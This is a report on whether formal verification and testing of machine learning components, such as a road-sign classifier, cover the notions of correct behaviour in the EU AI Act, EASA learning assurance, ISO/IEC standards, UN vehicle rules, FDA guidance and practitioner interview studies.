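# Do verification tools for machine learning cover what users and regulators mean by correct behaviour?

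## What it means to verify a machine learning component

A machine learning component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system, such as recognising road signs in a car. Verifying the component means checking that it meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a person or a program to check. Some verification tools try to prove this mathematically, while others run the component on chosen inputs or estimate how often it fails. Regulators, users and people affected by the system usually mean something wider by correct behaviour. They expect the component to do its intended job, fail safely, treat people fairly and stay reliable as conditions change.

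### A proof about a road sign

Suppose a car contains a classifier for British speed-limit signs. The classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, computes a score for each possible sign, and returns the one with the highest score. An engineer photographs a muddy 30 mph sign, and the classifier returns "50".

The engineer then runs a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. In this case, the set contains every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than 0.01, and the property is that the classifier's answer stays the same. The verifier finds a correct proof that the classifier returns "50" for all of these images, even though the car is in a 30 zone.

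The property in this example is local robustness, which means that the model's answer stays the same for every input within a small stated distance of one given input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual formula, which compares the model's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original. The formula does not include which sign is actually on the post. Researchers often partly address this by starting from images that have a human label and that the model already classifies correctly. A proof then shows that the model is correct on one photograph and on every image within the stated distance of it, provided that such small pixel changes never turn one sign into another.

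A classifier can be certified to keep its answer when an image is altered within a set limit and still be wrong, because an alteration within that limit can change what people see in the image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one case they turned a 3 into a 5, the difference between a 30 sign and a 50 sign, by changing only 20 pixels. They tested a classifier certified to give the correct digit for 87% of the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. They altered images within that limit to look like different digits, then asked people to label them. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm, and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance.

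The certificate was valid, but the classifier kept its answer when it should have changed it. A limit of 0.4 is large, and a smaller one leaves less room for this sort of attack. But models hardened against changes smaller than 0.1 were still more vulnerable to it than models with no hardening.

A better measure of distance than pixel differences would place any two pictures of a 30 sign closer together than a picture of a 30 sign and a picture of a 50 sign. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images in the first place, because anyone who had it could classify every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

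### Why there is no full specification

The full specification of some programs fits on one line. A sorting program, for example, must return the items it received, in order. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a small neural network with an equally short specification. It must return the larger of its two inputs, and its weights make it do so by computing max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. But engineers train a model on examples when they cannot write the rule themselves. As Bollig points out, a complete specification of an animal classifier would have to state when a picture represents a dog and when it represents a cat, and anyone who had such a rule would probably not need the network.

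*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from the engineer's point of view, arguing that specifying the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly. The gap therefore comes from the method, and a more careful engineer would not have closed it.

This rules out a full specification, but a partial one is still possible. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. It takes in five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, and returns one of five pieces of advice. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recount that the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft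 is directly ahead and approaching. A few numerical intervals can define that situation because each measurement has a physical meaning, but no interval of pixel values defines "a muddy 30 sign".

For images and text, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) judge in *The CAISAR Platform* that specifying the function itself is often impractical and may be impossible, whereas local robustness is always well defined. They say this is why research has concentrated on local robustness. This is a good reason for researchers to study the property, but a weaker one for regulators to accept it as evidence, because a property can be well defined without capturing what matters.

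Software testers face the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right, and the problem is finding one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, but they add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. When there is neither a written specification nor an automatic check, a person has to judge the output as a last resort.

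A person is a rather good oracle for road signs. Almost anyone can read the number in a photograph of one, so developers can measure a classifier's accuracy without a rule for what a 30 sign looks like. But people can label only thousands of photographs, while a verifier analyses a set of images far too large for anyone to inspect. For other components, even a single judgement is hard to get. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine Learning Testing* that people build many learning systems to answer questions that have no earlier answer. If a model predicts which patients will relapse, its developers may have to wait years to find out whether a prediction was correct.

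Partial oracles let testers check some behaviour without knowing the right answer. For example, a tester can add artificial fog to a road scene and require the classifier's output to stay the same. This catches a classifier whose output changes in fog, but, like a proof of local robustness, it misses one that misreads a muddy sign as "50" in all weathers.

### The right requirement, under the right conditions

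Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system are what the people concerned need. In standard 1012, the engineers' professional body IEEE (2024) describes verification as determining whether a product conforms to its requirements, and validation as determining whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. Suppose the specification for the sign classifier lists every permanent speed limit but omits the temporary ones at roadworks. The classifier could pass verification and still fail validation, because drivers need it to recognise temporary limits too.

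Machine learning engineers also use "validation" for the repeated checks they make during training to tune a model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, warn that these checks differ fundamentally from validation in software engineering, which is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A good "validation score" is therefore not evidence that a system has passed such an assessment.

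Ashmore and colleagues also describe how engineers should turn a requirement into something they can check. Engineers start with what a self-driving car must do on British roads, work out what its sign classifier must do, and then express that as tests and mathematical properties. They can lose some of the original intent at each step. Ashmore and colleagues remark that, for a car, robustness to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather, although contrast is much easier to express in a formula.

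Any requirement of this kind also needs an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the sign classifier, these might be British public roads, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) say that makers of self-driving cars tend to define the domain by describing scenarios. For aircraft, Kaakai and colleagues instead propose a list of parameters and a classification of the data that the component may receive.

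Parameters also make it possible to define rare conditions. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one parameter of the domain, and a corner case if it is rare on at least two. Low sun might be an edge case for the sign classifier, and low sun on a flooded road a corner case. Developers are still largely left to define the domain themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for doing so because EASA makes the domain central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on it.

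### The form of a formal property

Most properties that verifiers handle have one general form. Write f for the model, X for a set of inputs and Q for a condition on outputs. The property is then:

for every input x in X, the output f(x) satisfies Q.

In the aircraft example, X contains all measurements for which another aircraft is ahead and approaching, and Q excludes the advice "clear of conflict". For local robustness around a photograph x₀, X contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change in any single pixel, and ε is the maximum change allowed. Q is the condition that the same sign scores highest in both f(x) and f(x₀).

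A local property holds around one input, so a proof about the photograph of one muddy sign doesn't cover a photograph of the next sign. A global property holds across the whole input space, or across a large region of it specified in advance. Global robustness, for instance, requires the model to give the same answer to any two inputs x and x′ within ε of each other. The general form still fits if X becomes a set of pairs, but the verifier must analyse two runs of the model together.

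Strict global robustness, which requires any two neighbouring inputs to receive the same answer, is too demanding for a useful classifier. If an image of a 30 sign is changed in tiny steps into an image of a 50 sign, a classifier that reads both signs correctly must switch its answer at some step, and the images just before and after that step violate the condition. Researchers therefore weaken it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) requires neighbouring inputs to receive the same answer only when the model is highly confident about both. This suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, but it brings the property no closer to correctness, because a classifier that confidently returned "30" for every image would still be globally robust.

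A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that never reached a conclusion would also be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output violates Q. In practice, a run can end in a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion.

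According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers scale poorly to deep networks because their running time can grow exponentially, while incomplete verifiers lose precision and fail to prove properties that hold.

Soundness and completeness describe how a verifier's answers relate to the property it is given. Barr and colleagues apply the same two words to test oracles, where soundness means that whatever the oracle accepts is right. A sound verifier does not guarantee that the behaviour it proves is right. Given the property in the road-sign example, it will correctly prove that the classifier keeps returning "50".

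### Three questions about coverage

In this report, a requirement is covered to the extent that people can write it down, check it with a tool, and rely on the result in the deployed system. This differs from test coverage, which measures how much of a model or its inputs a set of tests exercises.

One question is whether the requirement can be written down precisely. "Small pixel changes do not alter the answer" can be written as a formula over pixels, but "the classifier reads every legible sign correctly" cannot, although people can judge it one photograph at a time. A precise statement may also be hard for people to check against what they meant. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property for small images of digits that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the standard file format for verifiers. Evidence on this question comes from laws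 and standards, interviews with users and engineers, and comparisons of formal definitions, such as those of fairness, with what courts and the public mean by the same words.

Whether a tool can check a network of realistic size depends heavily on the property being checked. Athavale and colleagues report that tools for local robustness can handle networks with thousands of neurons, the simple units that make up a network, while earlier verifiers for the kind of global robustness they study could handle only a few tens. Their own tool handles networks 500 neurons wide, with up to 561 input values. That is a large advance, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Most of the evidence about what tools can handle comes from competitions between verifiers and from published experiments. Where proof is not feasible, it also comes from studies of testing and of statistical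 guarantees, which bound the failure rate, with stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated source.

A verification result may not hold for the system in use. One difficulty is that the proof covers only the inputs in the set X, while the system must handle whatever images the camera delivers on the road. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those images. The common substitute is a collection of small neighbourhoods, one around each training image. Geng and colleagues found that, for handwritten digits, these neighbourhoods contained none of the test images. Images that fool the model lie closer to the training images than new, ordinary images do, so any neighbourhood small enough for the proof to succeed is too small to include the ordinary ones.

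Testing has a similar problem because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, test data usually do not fully represent future data. A classifier trained on last year's road signs may do badly when the highway authority changes the design.

The deployed program may also differ from the one that was verified. Alberti and colleagues note that software often rescales an image before the network receives it, a step the verified file omits. Most tools also reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Even a correct component can be part of a badly designed system, and a good system can tolerate an occasional misread sign, for example by checking it against a map. Trials of verification tools against aviation requirements, records of systems that failed in service, and results from monitoring systems in service all bear on how a component's correctness relates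 to that of the whole system.

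## What laws, regulators and standards ask for

Most official texts describe correct behaviour as a system doing its intended job, under the conditions in which people will use it, to a level that someone, usually the developer, has judged good enough. They seldom describe it as a property of a trained model. A few texts give the required level as a number, but it nearly always applies to the whole car or aircraft, not to the neural network inside it.

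### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems. Some are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. Others are products that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life, but sets no minimum figure. The developer must declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used, in the instructions for use. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A developer who declares that a system is right 80% of the time has met the duty to declare, but the article doesn't specify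 how to decide whether 80% is enough.

Robustness in Article 15 is also broader than the local robustness that formal verifiers prove. It means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and developers may achieve it with backup systems or fail-safe plans. A scan reader built on a fragile image model could partly meet this requirement by passing doubtful scans to a radiologist. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires technical measures against them only "where appropriate". A proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the model's answer would therefore count mainly as evidence of cybersecurity.

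Article 9 comes closest to requiring a specification. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its developer must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its intended purpose. The developer chooses these, but must do so before testing, and so cannot run the tests and then call any result "appropriate". Probabilistic thresholds suit tools that estimate a failure rate, such as one misread scan in a thousand, better than tools that prove something about every image close to one photograph.

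Two further articles set requirements that a verifier cannot check if it analyses only the trained model. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that other EU laws prohibit. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

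None of these obligations applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason for the postponement.

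Article 15 does not apply directly to some products. Cars and aircraft fall into a part of Annex I where EU institutions must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for the sector. A sign classifier in a car is therefore subject to vehicle law. The omnibus moved machinery into the same group and obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

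### The European standards that are still missing

The Act depends on harmonised standards to turn "appropriate" into engineering practice. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. This gives systems built to the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

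No such standard exists for accuracy or robustness. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the AI standards were first due in April 2025, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let a standard skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well, and to leave any comments for the next version.

The robustness work nevertheless went back a stage. A single draft on accuracy and robustness was open for comment until 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* page (ISS, 2025). By July, Luxembourg's standards portal listed a document on transparency under that draft's number, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Germany's standards institute then opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness. Both started on 4 August 2026, two days after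 the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for accuracy and its page for robustness.

The first standard to appear in support of the Act covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. Because it covers how a company organises its work, it cannot determine how accurate a classifier should be. CEN and CENELEC call it a harmonised standard, but in June the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) still listed it as not harmonised under the Act.

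A finished robustness standard might still leave the main choices open. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so engineers have to state which aspect of performance should remain stable, under which disturbances, and in what environment. The disturbances might be mud and fog for a sign classifier, or background noise for a speech recogniser. The Commission asked for a range of technical options that developers could match to a system's purpose. *Lost in Vagueness* finds that the planned standards do not yet offer this detail because they are written to cover every sector with the same text. The abstract of the planned accuracy standard, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also describes a document that is not specific to any sector.

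This gives the people who write the standards considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the meantime developers can turn to voluntary guidance, such as that from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, whose robustness guide names the old combined draft as a key technical reference.

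### Learning assurance in aviation

For ordinary aircraft software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can trace every piece of code to a requirement and test it. No single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements broken down this way may not fully describe how a trained model behaves.

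EASA's answer is learning assurance, a planned set of activities meant to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers first write requirements for the component and define its operational design domain. They work out what data would represent that domain, collect and label it, and keep separate sets for training and the final test. After training, they check that the model generalises, meaning that its performance carries over to data it has not seen. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since the conversion may change its behaviour. This second check deals with part of the problem Alberti and colleagues described, where the deployed program differs from the verified one.

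The main account of learning assurance is Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper came out in June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or be absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge.

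EASA's paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities suggests 15 questions for a regulator to ask an applicant. The first are about the system's intended function: what task it supports, which decisions it may influence, and what it should not be used for. Later questions are about whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the operator will notice declining performance or changing data.

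Only one of the 15 concerns verification of the model itself. It covers how the applicant shows that the model meets its intended function "at an appropriate level of performance" and has the required generalisation and robustness. A formal verifier could help show robustness, and EASA has sponsored trials of such tools.

"Appropriate" is less open to interpretation here than in the AI Act, because EASA wants the evidence linked to the aircraft's safety assessment. For large aeroplanes, that assessment has long used a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That limit applies to the aircraft's systems, so engineers still have to work out how often a particular network is allowed to be wrong, which depends on what else in the aircraft would catch the error.

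### Stability and robustness

EASA treats stability and robustness as separate objectives. A model is stable if, throughout its operational design domain, small changes to ordinary inputs produce only small changes in its output. Robustness concerns how the model behaves in adverse conditions, including edge cases, corner cases, inputs from outside the domain and deliberate attacks. For a sign classifier, a slight change in brightness would test stability, and low sun on a flooded road would test robustness.

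The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the term robustness for both stable output and maintained performance. In 2023 they published part 2 of their 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. It covers formal methods and includes stability among the robustness properties that these methods can assess. A draft of part 3, on statistical methods, defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input" and describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances (ISO/IEC, 2025).

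The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. Background speech and a cheap microphone test its robustness inside the domain, while Austrian German tests it outside. The draft also counts a change in the mix of users as a robustness concern. If developers assessed the recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, its measured performance may not hold where 80% of the speakers are men.

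These differences affect how people should read a certificate. A proof that small pixel changes leave the answer unchanged is evidence of stability for EASA, of robustness for ISO/IEC, and chiefly of cybersecurity under the AI Act. If a supplier labels the result "robustness verified", an aviation regulator might think it covers flooded roads and low sun, when it covers only slight changes to ordinary images. A classifier can also be stable and wrong, as when it keeps returning "50" for the muddy 30 sign.

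The ISO/IEC draft is stricter about procedure than about results. Developers must set thresholds for robustness and justify them in writing, but they choose the figures themselves. They must test disturbances one at a time and in meaningful combinations. If moving the network to new hardware changes its arithmetic, they should check that it still meets the thresholds. Once the network is in service, they must regularly collect fresh, representative data and use it to test the network against the same thresholds. A developer who followed all this would know much more about the deployed system than they could learn from a single proof, but could still have chosen a low threshold.

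Another draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3, which went back to its committee in October 2025, gives guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC (2025) treats these as complements to testing and states only that "some" AI systems can be verified against specifications. ISO/IEC also notes that consistent behaviour is not always desirable when the environment changes. This is compatible with the AI Act's requirement for consistent performance, because when signs are redesigned, a classifier must learn to respond to the new designs to keep reading them correctly.

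ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that an AI system may need. Its second edition, available as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), was still a draft when its public enquiry closed on 12 March 2026. The draft discusses seven product qualities: functional correctness, functional adaptability, robustness, user controllability, transparency, environmental sustainability and intervenability (a person's ability to step in). Another list, for the system in use, includes mitigating societal and ethical risks. Developers can check their requirements against these lists for omissions. Formal verifiers apply mainly to correctness and robustness, and the standard sets no required level for either.

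### Road vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

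British courts have long judged human drivers by a similar standard. Most people have some idea of what it means, but a program cannot check it until someone states what a driver who meets it would do in a given situation. Researchers have tried to do this by writing driving rules in formal logic.

For a few situations, UN Regulation 157 already gives an answer. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time left before the two cars would collide is more than

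v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to remove the speed difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before braking. If the automated car is 20 metres per second faster, it must avoid the collision whenever more than about 2 seconds remain. The rule also assumes that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An annex models a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

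The regulation also requires that, after requesting that the driver take over, the car normally wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

The cut-in rule has the general form of a formal property, namely that no collision follows any cut-in of a stated kind. But its inputs are the distances and speeds of real cars, while the networks in the automated car receive camera images or other sensor data. To prove the rule for the whole car, engineers would also have to prove that these networks measure the distances correctly. That proof requires a definition of every image that might show a car cutting in, and nobody has such a definition.

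A newer UN draft regulation, which a working party approved in January 2026, covers automated driving systems in general and depends less on formulas. It relies on an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, a documented safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service. This approach suits systems that must handle more situations than anyone could list, but assessors have to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough.

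ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, a classifier may misread a muddy sign even though the hardware and software work as designed. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they have set and justified. A formal verifier can help with a known hazard if engineers can define the inputs, but it cannot search for situations that nobody has specified.

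ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage the data accordingly, and present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is acceptable for its use. Both test results and proofs can serve as evidence. The specification sets no required level of accuracy for components.

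### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for its intended use. Depending on the type of device, the maker must either give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective or show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, applies these standards to trained models.

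The draft recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the patients for whom the device is intended. Makers should report the uncertainty in their results and show performance separately for groups such as women and men, or older and younger patients, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. They should also consider how clinicians will use the output, since a correct result can still do harm if a doctor misunderstands it. The draft sets no general accuracy figure, because a suitable one depends on the disease and on the consequences of a mistake, which are very different for a missed tumour and a false alarm.

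The FDA has a stricter arrangement for models that will change after approval. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a maker can submit a plan describing the intended changes, the tests for each new version and the results the version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. The maker still proposes the thresholds, but the FDA examines them beforehand and the maker has to keep to them. Under the AI Act, by contrast, developers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine their thresholds before the system goes on sale.

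### The recurring demands

The same demands recur across these fields. The table shows where a text sets a measurable threshold or leaves the choice to the developer.

| Demand | Texts that name a measurable threshold | Texts that leave the threshold to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the intended job accurately enough | None | AI Act (Articles 9 and 15), EASA, FDA, ISO/IEC 25059 |
| Keep performing under disturbance | None | AI Act (Article 15), EASA, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (with a written justification) |
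| Resist deliberate attack | None | AI Act (Article 15), EASA |
| Keep the whole vehicle or aircraft safe | UN Regulation 157, for listed situations; rules for large aeroplanes, for catastrophic failures | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800; the UK Act leaves it to ministers' safety principles |
| Fail safely or hand over control | UN Regulation 157 (10 seconds for the driver to respond) | AI Act (Article 15), EASA |
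| Let people oversee and override | AI Act (Article 14), for remote biometric identification only | AI Act (Article 14) for other systems, EASA |
| Use data that represent the people and conditions concerned | None | AI Act (Article 10), EASA, FDA |
| Avoid unfair differences between groups | None | AI Act (Article 10), EASA, FDA |
| Stay reliable in service | None | AI Act (Article 15), EASA, FDA, ISO/IEC 24029-3 |

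## What users and engineers say they expect

Laws and standards mostly leave developers to decide how good a system must be, so it matters what developers are aiming for and whether users need the same thing. Several interview studies and surveys cover developers' aims. The clearest evidence about users comes from an experiment that recorded what people did when the model they relied on changed.

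### Results that hold up in use

Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019) analysed questionnaire answers from 278 people who had worked on machine learning systems. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum summarises the features of machine learning that these engineers found most difficult. One is the lack of an oracle to decide whether an output is right. The engineers also said that no such system can be right every time, that its behaviour on untested data is uncertain, and that it depends heavily on the training data.

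These difficulties affect contracts as well as testing. In NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), Ishikawa explained that a developer of tax software can agree with a client beforehand on what the program will do, but nobody knows how accurate a trained model will be until someone has built it. Even if a trial version does well on trial data, the client may later complain that the finished system isn't accurate enough.

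Engineers also doubt the test scores they do have. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* and analysed 36 of the interviews. Several practitioners had deployed models that performed worse than their test scores suggested. Sometimes the score measured the wrong thing. For example, a shop's recommendation engine can become more accurate without raising revenue if the products it recommends earn little profit. In other cases the rest of the system mattered more, as when a search engine got better at understanding queries but its results did not improve.

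Some of these engineers simulated the conditions of use, but simulations have errors too. One simulation left out a delay in the data, so the deployed model had to predict further ahead than its developers had planned. Other engineers measured business results directly, but then had to decide what to measure. One who tracked how often customers returned their purchases called the link between returns and satisfaction "just a belief".

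Côté and colleagues then asked 21 other practitioners how often they encountered each of 18 problems. The most frequent were judging the quality of a dataset, coping with unreliable outside data providers, and defining a good business metric. The sample leans towards commercial software. One Montreal company employed 14 of the 42 interviewees, and only one person in the analysed group worked in healthcare. No interviewee described a problem with unintended bias in data, which the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for. Their data may still have been biased, since people can only report problems they have noticed.

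*Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports similar doubts from interviews with 18 practitioners. All of them worked to raise overall scores, but they also checked their models on real uses. Ten kept test sets for particular behaviours, such as coping with common typing errors. Eight wanted to do this kind of detailed testing but did not.

An accuracy score can represent the expectation that a model will work in practice, but only if the test data resemble the data the model will receive in use and the score measures what the client cares about. A local robustness property does not cover whether the model's answers are useful.

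### Requirements precise enough to check

Non-functional requirements are qualities a system should have, such as reliability or fairness, as opposed to the tasks it performs. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, asked ten practitioners which of these matter for machine learning. Their answers included accuracy, fairness, usability, reliability and testability. One person added "retrainability", which covers when and how to retrain a model and on what data.

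The ten interviewees could measure accuracy with standard scores, but found fairness, explainability and usability much harder to measure. A safety expert from the car industry knew of no measure of whether a machine learning system was safe. Eight interviewees applied these requirements to the model, and only four to the whole system, which is where regulators usually set theirs. Some did not know the term "non-functional requirement", so the interviewers showed them a standard list of software qualities, which may have influenced their answers. Six worked in Sweden.

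Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about safety-critical systems for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Most came from companies in areas such as cars and telecommunications. One interviewee pointed out that requiring images to "contain a road" leaves open what sort of road. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for when a dataset was complete.

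Even when an operational design domain includes rain, engineers still have to decide how much rain, and what kind, their data should contain. Heyn and colleagues also found that the available data can determine the domain, whereas EASA expects the domain to determine the data.

Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave little suitable guidance. One explained that ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars, limits the number of hardware faults per hour but prescribes only a process for software.

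Engineers can report accuracy separately for rain, snow and darkness once they have agreed what each condition includes. Ashmore and colleagues noted that robustness to "varying weather" is harder to put into a formula.

### Evidence for people outside the team

Engineers also need to justify their systems to auditors and regulators. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed fourteen practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked mainly with data and models, and four had legal and compliance roles. Most knew the EU's data protection law (GDPR) well, but awareness of the AI Act was less consistent.

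The engineers' tools could show that a new version of a model used an extra data field, but not why the team had added it or whether they were legally allowed to use it. When someone asked, engineers had to reconstruct the reasons by hand. One spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. Another described trying to fix a model that worked poorly for some groups. The business wanted to keep the model in service, so the decision became "a negotiation". Several said such fixes rarely had clear criteria for success.

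The interviewers recruited through professional contacts and events, and their sample leans towards men and employees of large companies. People may also be cautious when discussing their employer's compliance, so the interviewers promised anonymity and asked about invented cases as well as real ones. They did not observe the work itself.

An auditor who asks where the data came from or who approved its use needs records that the trained model does not contain. Neither an accuracy score nor a robustness property can provide this information.

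### Errors that people can predict

These five studies interviewed people who build or oversee models, not the patients, drivers or passengers who depend on them. They also recorded what people said they wanted, which can differ from what helps them in practice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied behaviour directly in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paying online workers to play a game in which an AI helper, right 80% of the time at first, labelled objects as defective or not.

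For each object, a player could accept the helper's label or work out the answer by another method. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. The other method was always right, but it earned nothing because of the extra effort. A player who accepted every label would on average earn

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object.

Players could therefore earn money only by learning when to trust the helper. They could learn this because its errors followed a pattern, such as mislabelling every blue square. Players found the pattern easier to learn when it involved few features and had no random exceptions.

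Halfway through the 150 objects, the experimenters raised the helper's accuracy to 85%. One group did better after an update that only removed errors, so that the helper might, for example, fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects the helper had previously labelled correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old helper, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

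The update raised the game's average payment to someone who accepted every label from nothing to 1 cent per object, but players who had learned the helper's weaknesses lost out.

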